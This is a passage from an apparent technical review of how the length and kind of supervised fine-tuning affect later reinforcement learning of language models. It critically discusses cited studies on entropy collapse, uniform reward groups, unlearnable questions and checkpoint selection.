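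Pooling would give the cue-following model mixed groups almost every time, but the model might still rely on the cue, because the method trains on all the pooled rollouts as if they were responses to the original wording. If the original wording is the familiar version, the successes mostly reinforce what the model already does with it, but if it is the unfamiliar version, the model can learn to use solutions it found through a paraphrase.

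*P^2O* (2026) found that adding an optimised prompt template restored differences in reward on questions where all six rollouts had failed. New attempts without the template would also have succeeded on some of these questions, since a question with a 5% success rate has a 26% chance of at least one success in six attempts. Neither study varied SFT, so neither can show that memorised cues caused the uniform groups.

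### Five lengths of fine-tuning

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested whether long SFT deprives GRPO of signal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on 5,000 problems with solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints after 1.0, 1.9, 2.9, 3.8 and 5.8 epochs, then trained each one with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight and rewarding only programs that passed every test. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

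The RL stage used 1,096 other problems, each of which the 2.9-epoch checkpoint had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts. The test set was 40 problems from HumanEval+, a collection of short Python tasks. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The peak comes from tests every 50 steps during RL, with 20 attempts per problem. The last two columns come from tests with 128 attempts per problem.

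| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

Longer SFT raised accuracy before RL but lowered peak accuracy during RL. Developers often start RL from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, which here would have been the worst starting point.

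The size of the effect is uncertain because the two kinds of test give different results. On the 128-attempt test, RL lowered pass@10 at every SFT length, and the 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch checkpoints finished 0.044 apart, whereas their peaks during RL were 0.325 apart. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint also scored higher on the 128-attempt test after RL than at its peak during RL, which couldn't happen if both tests measured the same thing. That checkpoint still ranked last on both tests.

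### The threshold and a second model

Aphale and Liu explain the result with a threshold, the success rate below which more than half of groups are uniform. Setting $p^g + (1-p)^g$ equal to one half gives a threshold of 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for groups of eight, 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32. The formula is symmetric, so most groups of eight are also uniform when the success rate is above 0.917.

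In their account, long SFT makes rollouts nearly identical, early RL pushes pass@1 below the threshold, and the updates then become too small for the model to recover. In one seed, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50 of RL to 0.020 at step 200. At 0.020, the formula gives 85% uniform groups. But 0.020 is the average accuracy on 40 test problems, and the RL problems were different and specially selected, so the true share of uniform groups during training could have been quite different.

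Aphale and Liu also argue that sampling more rollouts can't rescue a collapsed model, because doubling the group size only halves the threshold. This seems too pessimistic. With a success rate of 2%, 73% of groups of 64 rollouts would contain both successes and failures. However, sampling that many rollouts would take a lot of compute, and most of the successes could still be lucky.

They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at four SFT lengths, from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. As SFT lengthened, entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 and pass@1 rose from 0.351 to 0.413. RL then raised pass@10 slightly at every length, by 0.003 to 0.024, and the checkpoints with longer SFT did not end up worse. The threshold account predicts this, since pass@1 was more than four times the threshold throughout. But the DeepSeek model was larger, came from another model family and was trained on a different set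 of RL problems, and any of these differences could explain its stability.

### A warning test based on entropy

Aphale and Liu propose two checks to save computing power. The first flags a checkpoint if its entropy before RL is below 0.18 nats. The second, at step 150 of RL, flags the run if entropy has fallen by more than half since step 10. Stopping there saves 62.5% of a 400-step run. The table shows the results for one seed.

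| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Fall in entropy, steps 10 to 150 | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | Neither check |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | Entropy before RL |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both checks |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | Neither check |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both checks |

The worst checkpoint failed both checks, but the 3.8-epoch checkpoint passed both despite having the second-lowest peak. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint failed the entropy check even though it had the highest pass@10 after RL. In their conference slides, Aphale and Liu advise developers to reject any checkpoint with entropy below 0.18 nats, yet they credit the test with selecting the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which is below that limit.

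They also chose the cutoffs using the same Qwen runs that the checks then classified. Across the 15 combinations of SFT length and seed, entropy before RL had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the peak during RL. But the five average peaks have a perfect rank correlation with the number of SFT epochs, so anything that changes steadily with longer SFT would correlate with them too. No DeepSeek checkpoint had an average entropy below the cutoff, which fits their stability.

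The entropy measurement is a weak measure of how varied the rollouts were. Aphale and Liu calculated it from the model's prediction at the start of a response, without generating any text. A model that has learned to open every response with the same tag will have low entropy there, even if it goes on to write very different programs.

### Two failed rescues

Aphale and Liu tried two ways to repair the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, using one seed. One was a penalty for moving away from the starting model during RL, which lowered the checkpoint's peak pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. The same penalty lowered the 1.0-epoch checkpoint's peak from 0.824 to 0.684. They tried only one penalty strength, so a different one might have worked better.

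They also fine-tuned a 5.8-epoch model with label smoothing, so that the SFT target gave the reference token 90% of the probability instead of all of it, and spread the other 10% over the whole vocabulary. This model had the highest entropy in the study and by far the highest pass@1 before RL, at 0.600, but its peak pass@10 during RL was the lowest, at 0.214.

This result is hard to reconcile with a vanishing signal. If the smoothed model had solved every problem 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of its groups of eight would have been uniform. Even with large differences between problems, the model should have started with plenty of signal. Aphale and Liu suggest that smoothing moves probability from correct tokens to irrelevant ones, so higher entropy no longer means more useful variety. That would normally lower pass@1, but pass@1 more than tripled.

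### Why did accuracy fall?

A uniform group produces no update, so a model that gets only uniform groups should stop changing rather than get worse. Aphale and Liu attribute the continued decline to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Both effects look far too small to explain it. If RL used the same weight decay as SFT, 400 steps at the stated learning rate would shrink the parameters by less than one part in a million, and momentum normally fades within a few dozen steps.

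The timing is also wrong. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint began RL with a pass@1 of 0.187, more than twice the threshold, and by step 50 its pass@1 had fallen to 0.085, still just above the threshold. Over half of the drop to 0.020 had therefore happened by then, although the exact share is uncertain because the two kinds of test disagree. Pass@10 recovered from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400, so the model was still changing after it had supposedly frozen.

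The rollouts also don't seem to have been nearly identical. At step 200, pass@1 was 2.0% and pass@10 was 17.6%. If the rollouts on each problem were identical, ten attempts would solve no more problems than one. If the model had a 2% chance on every problem, pass@10 would be 18.3%, close to the observed figure. Its few successes therefore came from many different problems. A cue-following model should instead solve some problems almost always and others almost never.

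Something other than missing signal must have lowered the model's accuracy. Noisy updates from rare successes may be the cause. Another possible cause is lazy likelihood displacement, which *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) defines as training that lowers the probability of a correct response or barely raises it. This can happen because penalising a wrong rollout also affects similar text in correct rollouts.

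*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found this effect often in agents that use tools. It was strongest when the model gave wrong rollouts a low probability and represented them internally much like correct ones. A memorising model might meet both conditions on familiar questions, where a rare failure closely resembles the usual solution and gets the largest penalty. This is speculation, since the experiments did not compare models with different amounts of SFT.

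Numerical precision problems in the training software can also contribute to instability. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to complete tasks in simulated apps using DAPO, and entropy collapsed. After fixes to numerical precision, the same algorithm made entropy rise quickly. Aphale and Liu also used a form of DAPO, but all their checkpoints had the same set-up, so a precision problem alone wouldn't explain why longer SFT led to worse results.

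### Less variety but no less signal

Some other results do link low entropy to poor learning. *POPE* (2026) found that when RL started from a fine-tuned model, entropy stayed low and the model solved fewer hard problems than with the paper's own method. But that method also gave the model the first part of correct solutions during RL, so entropy was not the only difference.

In the Stanford student report *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, Gupta counted the uniform groups during training. The task was to combine three or four numbers into an equation with a given result. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a short SFT stage before RL with RLOO, a method that also compares rollouts within a group. Over 100 steps, the share of structurally distinct answers within a group fell from 87% to 59%, but the share of uniform groups stayed at about 28%.

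At the start, nearly all the uniform groups consisted of wrong answers in the right format. By the end, 84% contained only correct answers, because the model had learned to solve those problems reliably. Less variety was therefore partly a sign of success, which the total share of uniform groups alone would not have shown.

Gupta also found a failure that uniform groups can't explain. The share of rollouts with no readable answer rose from 2% to 26%, almost always because the model was still trying combinations when it reached the length limit. Gupta tested only one small model on one task, but the result shows that fewer distinct rollouts don't always mean less signal. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found larger gradients during RL in over-trained models than in moderately trained ones, although the over-trained models' parameters changed less.

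### Questions that stay unlearnable

Mixed groups don't guarantee learning either. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics questions that a model solved less than 10% of the time before RL. They called a question unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran GRPO three times and counted only questions that were unlearnable in every run.

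| Outcome for hard questions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of each model's hard questions. The remaining questions gave different results in different runs.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the unlearnable questions simply had too few successes. They gave every group exactly one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct rollouts when necessary. The learnable questions still improved, though more slowly than before, while the unlearnable ones didn't improve despite having the same mixture of rewards. Training on the unlearnable questions alone with 64 rollouts each didn't close the gap, and neither did SFT on correct solutions from another model. Loosening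 the clipping rule or removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help either.

The unlearnable questions did differ in their gradients. For each question, Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which its correct rollouts would move the model's parameters. These directions were similar across easy questions, but each unlearnable question had a distinct one, so practice on other questions probably helped little with it. The correct rollouts for unlearnable questions also often contained incoherent or wrong reasoning, which suggests that many were lucky.

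This is an alternative to the cue-based explanation. These experiments didn't involve long SFT on a narrow set of solutions, yet performance on many hard questions still didn't improve. If a fine-tuned model makes no progress on variants during RL, it may simply be unable to solve them yet by sound reasoning. In that case, rewording is unlikely to help much. Chen and colleagues found that data augmentation didn't make the gradients of unlearnable questions more similar to those of other questions, though extensive extra training before RL did have this effect for hard questions.

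The two explanations can also overlap. When Chen and colleagues ran RL for longer, rewards on some unlearnable questions rose sharply while accuracy on the validation questions fell, possibly because the model had begun to memorise those unlearnable questions' answers during RL itself.

### The missing experiment

No known study measures both reliance on surface cues and the stability of RL in the same training run. Aphale and Liu varied the length of SFT and followed the model through RL, but they didn't test the model on reworded versions of its training problems. Their results would look the same if long SFT had damaged the model in some way unrelated to cues.

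Jin and colleagues came closer by testing 16 SFT checkpoints on the card game before and after RL, under both the trained rule and a changed one. They linked RL's failures at late checkpoints to unbalanced rewards. But they changed a rule in the instructions rather than the wording of a question, and the new rule also required unfamiliar arithmetic. They didn't measure how the share of mixed groups differed between the two rules.

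Lu and colleagues varied the wording of prompts during RL rather than during SFT. Training with a single template collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while training with mixed templates continued past 2,000 steps. They suggest that each template adds its own quirks to the gradient, and that these partly cancel out when several templates are mixed. This is the best evidence that repeated wording can affect the stability of RL, but the model may have learned whatever habit caused the collapse during RL rather than SFT.

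Other research links memorisation to RL, but not through SFT cues. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models whose rewards levelled off quickly often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them, and it traced the difference between models to pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), RL with random or deliberately wrong rewards led a model to recall memorised answers to test questions that had appeared in its earlier training data. Recalling answers can raise rewards, so a stable reward curve is not evidence that a model has stopped relying on memory.

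## How much of the damage from long fine-tuning can reinforcement learning repair?

RL can undo part of the damage from long SFT, but in several experiments the models with the longest SFT still performed worse after RL than models with less SFT. None of these experiments shows that memorised surface cues are the reason, and some results suggest other causes.

### Two epochs or thirty-two

*When RL Fails after SFT* makes the most direct comparison. The researchers fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs. The data, their order and the learning rate were the same throughout, so the checkpoints differ only in training length.

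| Before RL | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training solutions | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| MATH-500, several attempts | 30.5% | 27.0% |

The researchers then trained both checkpoints the same way with GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the 2-epoch model rose from 10.8% to 20.0%. The 32-epoch model started slightly higher, at 11.8%, but reached only 17.5%. RL still improved the over-trained model a good deal, so "fails" in the title is too strong, but the extra SFT lowered the final result. In their survey, Yu and colleagues similarly report that several epochs help when SFT is the only stage, while earlier checkpoints can be better starting points for RL.

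The over-trained model had clearly memorised its training solutions. Its loss of 0.002 per token corresponds to a typical probability of 0.998 for each token, so it would reproduce a 300-token solution word for word about 55% of the time. At a loss of 0.111, the chance is less than one in a hundred trillion. These figures measure only verbatim recall of solutions, and the researchers did not test whether the model also relied on the wording of questions.

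The extra epochs also moved a small number of weights very far from their original values. RL changed the weights much less than SFT had, so these large shifts remained.

During RL, the over-trained model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, yet its weights moved less and its reward improved less. The researchers suggest that long SFT leaves the model in a "sharp" region, where small changes to the weights have large effects on the loss.

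The optimiser, AdamW, may explain part of the puzzle. It divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so larger gradients alone don't produce larger steps. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 at every step, while another's alternates between 10 and −9. The second gradient averages 0.5 but has a typical size of about 9.5, so the second weight moves on average about 5% as far per step as the first. Large gradients that keep changing direction would therefore fit the results. Rewards that depend on a few lucky rollouts could produce such gradients, but the researchers did not measure whether the direction changed from step to step.

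### Restoring plasticity

The researchers say the over-trained model has lost plasticity, meaning its ability to improve through RL. This explanation is circular because it only restates that RL improves the model little. The low entropy and the jumps in the weights are more informative, since both can be measured before RL starts.

To restore plasticity, the researchers first average the over-trained model with the base model, weight by weight:

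$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{over-trained}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, their usual setting, averaging halves every change that SFT made to the weights, so the largest changes shrink the most in absolute terms. For example, a weight that SFT had pushed from 0.2 to 0.9 falls to 0.55.

Next, they reset the neurons that contribute most to overconfident predictions. A neuron here means one row or column of a weight matrix. The researchers give the base model and the over-trained model the same solutions and pick the tokens where the two models' entropies differ most. For each of these tokens, they estimate how much each neuron raises the token's score. In the simplest case, the contribution of neuron $i$ is

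$$s_i = a_i\,\langle w_i, d\rangle$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ is its output weights, and $d$ is the direction in the model's internal state that raises the score of that token. The top 1% of neurons for each token get their base-model values back. The whole repair takes about three minutes on one GPU.

The table shows average scores after RL. The second column covers three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which the researchers treat as out-of-distribution.

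| Starting point for RL | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 20.0% | 14.1% |
| 32 epochs | 17.5% | 12.2% |
| 32 epochs, averaged | 19.3% | 14.8% |
| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 19.7% | 15.3% |

Averaging alone recovered most of the lost performance in mathematics. Before RL, however, the fully repaired model scored 8.1%, below both original checkpoints.

The benefit of resetting neurons is less certain. Over all eight tests, averaging alone gave 17.0%, and resetting 1% of neurons per token raised this to 17.5%. Resetting 0.5% gave 16.7% and resetting 4% gave 15.6%, both lower than averaging alone. The researchers also compared these settings on the benchmarks they used for the main results, which favours the setting they chose.

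The scores on the other three tests are weak evidence of reasoning. After the repair and RL, the model scored 12.9%, 26.2% and 6.9%. Two of the tests mostly offer four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the third offers up to ten. When scores are this low, an increase may only mean that the model gave a readable answer more often.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent in τ-bench, where a second model plays the customer. Both SFT and RL used retail tasks. After RL, the moderately trained model completed 78.3% of retail test tasks, the repaired model 77.0% and the over-trained model 70.3%. On airline tasks, the over-trained model did best with 19.9%, followed by the repaired model with 17.5% and the moderately trained model with 16.1%. Long SFT therefore hurt performance on the trained kind of task but not on the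 related one, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the model depended narrowly on training cues.

The overconfident neurons were largely the same across prompts. Many were in the last several layers, and the tokens involved were mostly logical connectives. The researchers conclude that the overconfidence comes from a stable set of parameters rather than from individual prompts. The overlap is some evidence against question-specific cues as the cause, since these might be expected to involve different neurons for different questions. It doesn't rule them out, because the method ranks neurons by how strongly they promote the next token, and many cues could act through the same final neurons.

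### An early peak and a partial recovery

A model can also lose accuracy under changed conditions while still improving on its training task. Jin and colleagues tracked this decline during SFT on the card game, then ran RL from many checkpoints. Llama-3.2-11B had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rule, where J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13, peaked around checkpoint 140 and then fell. Meanwhile, accuracy on new hands under the training rule kept rising and the loss on those hands kept falling, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed the problem.

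RL restored part of the lost accuracy when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but not when it started earlier or later. It generally did not take the model above its early peak.

A second sweep, with Qwen-2.5-7B and GRPO, gives exact figures. The table shows accuracy in per cent at seven of the 16 checkpoints.

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before → after RL | Changed rule, before → after RL |
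|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 → 20.6 | 19.7 → 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 → 32.9 | 17.5 → 13.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 → 32.9 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 → 47.7 | 14.1 → 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 → 63.3 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 → 57.3 | 18.0 → 8.6 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 → 73.1 | 12.8 → 9.8 |

The best score after RL, from checkpoint 800, equals the early peak at checkpoint 100. The test has only 234 hands, so the changed-rule scores in the table have standard errors of about 1.8 to 2.6 points, and many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because RL raised accuracy under the changed rule at all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 and lowered it at all five from 1,200 onwards.

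### Are skewed rewards to blame?

Jin and colleagues' main experiments used PPO, an RL algorithm that compares each result with a learned prediction of the reward, whereas GRPO uses a group average. They attribute the limits of the recovery to the balance of rewards. If nearly every rollout fails, as happens early in SFT, or nearly every one succeeds, as happens late, the updates depend on a few unusual rollouts and become unstable. For Llama, RL worked when the success rate under the training rule was roughly between 40% and 80%. The advantages were also more evenly spread at those checkpoints.

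The Qwen results don't fit this account well. RL improved checkpoints 400 to 700, where success was 32% to 35%, and harmed those from 1,200 onwards, where success was 61% to 68%. If every hand were equally hard, about 19% of GRPO's groups of four would be uniform at a success rate of 35%, and about 16% at 61%. The late checkpoints should therefore have had at least as much signal as the earlier ones that improved. Hands differ in difficulty, however, and a model that has memorised some of them would produce more uniform groups than these estimates suggest. Jin and colleagues do not report how many groups were uniform.

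RL still improved some results in these late runs. From checkpoint 1,500, it raised accuracy under the training rule from 61.1% to 67.5% but lowered it under the changed rule from 14.1% to 7.7%. This looks like further specialisation rather than unstable training. The RL stage also used the training rule, which counts every face card as 10, so a model that always used 10 would lose no reward by ignoring the rule.

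This is one of the better hints that reliance on a fixed prompt can persist through RL, but it remains an inference, because the unfamiliar sums could also explain the failures. Jin and colleagues suggest that as SFT continues, the model assigns the face cards their old values more often, even as its arithmetic improves. Their published error counts don't show this. The share of steps with wrong numbers fell from 4.3% at checkpoint 50 to 2.9% at checkpoint 150, where the counts end, just as the decline begins.

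### What recovers outside the card game

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen models on Open-R1, a public set of reasoning solutions, and then trained them on mathematics with DAPO. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 55.3% to 51.1% during SFT and rose to 54.6% after RL, recovering about 85% of the loss. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 46.4% to 42.0% and then rose to 43.6%, recovering about 36% of the loss.

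Recovery differed between skills, which the averages don't show. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, the larger model's score fell from 61.4% to 52.1% and recovered only to 52.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it fell from 67.1% to 65.7% and then rose to 71.4%. RL on mathematics made the model better at other hard questions but hardly better at following instructions. This matters because several of the failures with fixed prompts came from ignored instructions.

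On the public benchmarks, SFT seems to have lowered the average score from the start, because the scores that Jin and colleagues list as the out-of-distribution peak are the same as the models' scores before SFT. In the card game, some SFT helped the model under the changed rule before more SFT hurt it.

How much RL recovered again depended on the checkpoint it started from. Jin and colleagues published results for RL on the smaller model from five SFT checkpoints, covering four of the benchmarks. RL raised the average score by 0.1 points from checkpoint 200, by 2.2 from checkpoint 600 and by 1.2 from checkpoint 1,400. It barely changed the average when it started from checkpoint 1,800, and lowered it by 2.0 points from checkpoint 2,400. None of the five runs came close to the original model's average of 58.2%.

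RL without SFT can also do damage. Applying 400 steps of GRPO directly to the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a safety benchmark from 74.5% to 6.5%. So RL has no general tendency to restore lost abilities, and the recovery after SFT needs a more specific explanation.

Jin and colleagues looked for that explanation in the weights, using singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix $W$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$. The singular values in $\Sigma$ give the strength of each component, and the singular vectors in $U$ and $V$ give its direction. Restoring the singular values from an earlier checkpoint barely changed accuracy, but restoring the singular vectors changed it substantially. They conclude that forgetting and recovery correlate strongly with rotation of the singular vectors.

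The experiment shows less than it seems to, because two of its results were predictable. The singular values had hardly changed during SFT, so restoring them left the model nearly as it was. Restoring all the vectors in a matrix nearly recreates the earlier matrix, so it is no surprise that this brought back earlier behaviour. The results for separate layers are more informative. In Llama, restoring the first ten layers or the last five recovered accuracy under the changed rule, which suggests that those layers held much of the damage. Such restorations affected Qwen's accuracy under that rule much less.

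### Problems that the model can't yet solve

SFT should be most useful on problems where RL finds no successes to reward. *POPE* tested this on 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts at each. The researchers tried fine-tuning the model on full human-written solutions, and on just the opening of each solution followed by a correct continuation from the model itself.

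| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| RL without SFT | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT on openings and own continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

The researchers introduce both SFT methods as SFT followed by RL, but they later describe the RL stage as an additional experiment, so the last two rows may show SFT alone. In that experiment, they started RL from the model trained on openings and continuations. Its entropy stayed low throughout, and it solved barely more hard problems than the model trained with RL without SFT.

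According to the researchers, training for many epochs on human solutions makes the model memorise them, which leaves too little entropy for exploration. When training stops early, the model has high entropy but can't reliably write in either its own style or the human one. If so, there may be no good stopping point for this kind of data.

Memorisation can't fully explain the damage. The hard problems in the table are the ones whose solutions the researchers used for SFT, so a model that had memorised those solutions should have answered far more than 2% of the problems correctly. The fall on AIME, whose problems were not in the SFT set, suggests a broader disruption. The researchers note that human solutions follow a very different style of reasoning from the model's own. Copying an unfamiliar style could do this damage without teaching the model any link between a question's wording and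 its answer.

### Smaller gains from a better start

A shrinking gain from RL doesn't always mean that SFT has done harm. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about spreadsheets and databases by writing and running code. They varied the number of SFT epochs before RL, using 3,843 examples for training and 240 tasks for testing. RL added less after more SFT epochs, but the models that started RL with higher scores also finished with higher scores.

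A model can gain less from RL simply because it starts with fewer errors to fix. If RL always fixes a quarter of the remaining errors, a model that starts at 40% gains 15 points and finishes at 55%, while one that starts at 60% gains 10 points and finishes at 70%. To show that long SFT did harm, researchers need to find a lower final score, as in the 32-epoch experiment and in Aphale and Liu's work on programming. Qiao and colleagues did not find one over the range they tested.

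Their full-scale comparison does show that RL after SFT can add very little. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SFT alone averaged 62.5% on three benchmarks, and SFT followed by RL averaged 63.4%. The RL runs often collapsed, so to get even this small gain the researchers ran many trials and chose a checkpoint that did well on validation data.

Qiao and colleagues got a much better result, 68.1%, by continuing SFT during RL with a combined loss:

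$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

They lowered $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.05 during training. In exploratory runs, keeping $\gamma$ high made the reward rise briefly and then fall while entropy collapsed. Setting $\gamma$ to zero, with no SFT beforehand, made the reward fall almost from the start. The same imitation loss could therefore prevent a collapse or contribute to one, depending on how long it dominated.

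Qiao and colleagues think that prolonged imitation trapped the model in the rigid reasoning patterns of its examples, which all came from one teacher model. Such a habit of style would appear in every response. They did not test whether the model had linked particular patterns to particular wordings.

### Wrong solutions and shuffled solutions

The studies discussed so far varied how long SFT lasted or whose solutions it used. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the relation between each question and its solution, which comes closer to testing the role of cues.

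The researchers first used RL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of several kinds of puzzle. Each trained copy then attempted new puzzles of the kind it had trained on, and the researchers sorted its attempts into correct and incorrect sets. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on one of the two sets and then ran RL on it.

Training on incorrect solutions did surprisingly little harm. After RL, the models trained on the two sets improved or declined on the same tasks, except for a puzzle about statements that refer to each other. On Countdown, the equation puzzle that Gupta also used, the two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model finished at 37.5% and 40.5%.

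A model can still learn a lot from wrong Countdown attempts, because they typically use the given numbers, work towards the given target and put the answer in the right format. A model that imitates them will sometimes reach the target, and RL can then reinforce those successes.

Cai and colleagues' best SFT data included worked solutions that backtrack after a wrong step. With this data intact, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 69.7% on Countdown after RL. They also trained a model on a version in which they had shuffled the solutions, together with their answers, so that each question had the solution to a different puzzle. Every example was still well formed, but when RL started from this model, the reward on Countdown and on a pattern-finding puzzle rose negligibly over 60 to 80 updates and then stalled.

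Cai and colleagues concluded from the model's outputs that it had overfitted to false pairings of questions and solutions, and that RL could not undo this. In one published Countdown attempt, the reasoning does not support the answer. The model labels one step a dead end, goes back a step, reaches 933 and labels that a match for the problem, but then submits an expression that equals −1,377.

But the model may simply have learned to ignore the question. In a shuffled set, the question carries no information about the solution that follows it. Unless the model memorises individual pairs, it gets the lowest loss with

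$$\pi(y \mid x) = p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is how often the solution $y$ appears in the whole set, whatever the question. On a new puzzle, such a model writes a plausible solution to a different puzzle. The reward was 0.1 for the right format and 0.9 for the right answer, so nearly every rollout would earn exactly 0.1, and RL would have no differences to learn from. The stall would then come from a lack of successes, with no need for memorised pairings.

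The two explanations predict different answers to the original SFT questions. A model that had memorised the pairings would tend to answer each question with the wrong solution it was paired with in training, whereas a model that ignored the questions could give any of the solutions. Cai and colleagues did not report testing this.

Either way, RL seems to depend more on whether the model's attempts respond to the question than on whether the SFT solutions were correct. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models wrote the incorrect solutions themselves, while the researchers' search programs produced the shuffled ones. The amount of mismatched data may matter too. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ten mismatched examples still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score, though by less than ten matching ones did.

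Shuffling is also a much more severe fault than reliance on a surface cue. It removes any useful connection between the question and the solution, so the model fails on almost every question. A model that relies on the phrase "right angle" still responds to a feature of the question, though the wrong one. It can answer most familiar questions correctly, and RL will reward those answers.

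## Can the outcome of reinforcement learning be predicted from the fine-tuned model?

A fine-tuned model's accuracy roughly predicts how well it will do after RL. Its loss on held-out solutions and its pass@k at large k are often better predictors, but both have failed in some experiments.

Developers need to predict the outcome of RL to choose which SFT checkpoint to use. According to *When RL Fails after SFT*, they often have to start RL from several checkpoints and compare the results, because the usual SFT metrics measure how well a model imitates rather than how much it can still improve.

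### Better scores before RL, worse results after it

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues used more than a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics solutions from stronger models, varying the number, length and repetition of the examples. Then they ran GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

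For each SFT recipe, the study ran RL at least four times, tested several checkpoints per run and kept the best result. A run that improved and then collapsed would therefore be scored by its best checkpoint. The results show how well a model can perform after RL, but give little information about how stable the training is.

Repeating the same examples raised Mistral's SFT score for up to four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. With Qwen, more epochs raised the SFT score far above the base model's but lowered the score after RL, so RL with no SFT would have worked better. In another Qwen comparison, SFT on the longest solutions, or on 10,000 of the longest plus 10,000 of the shortest, improved the score after RL, while the other SFT sets made it clearly worse than RL alone.

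Some repetition did help. For the same SFT compute, models trained for two epochs on half the examples usually did better than models trained for one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

The length of the solutions mattered too. Llama and Mistral improved faster during SFT on the shortest solutions than on randomly chosen ones, but performed worse after RL. One of the short solutions is about 700 tokens long, while the long ones run to about 8,000. Kang and colleagues suggest that the short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, and that the model learns less about reasoning from them.

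Changing the loss function can cause a similar reversal. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) compared 19 models trained on logic puzzles with different SFT objectives. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best SFT score came from an objective that ignored every token the model considered improbable. After identical RL, that model scored lowest, below the one trained with ordinary SFT. *PriFT* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a reweighted form of SFT called DFT produced a stronger checkpoint that gained less from RL, especially in pass@16.

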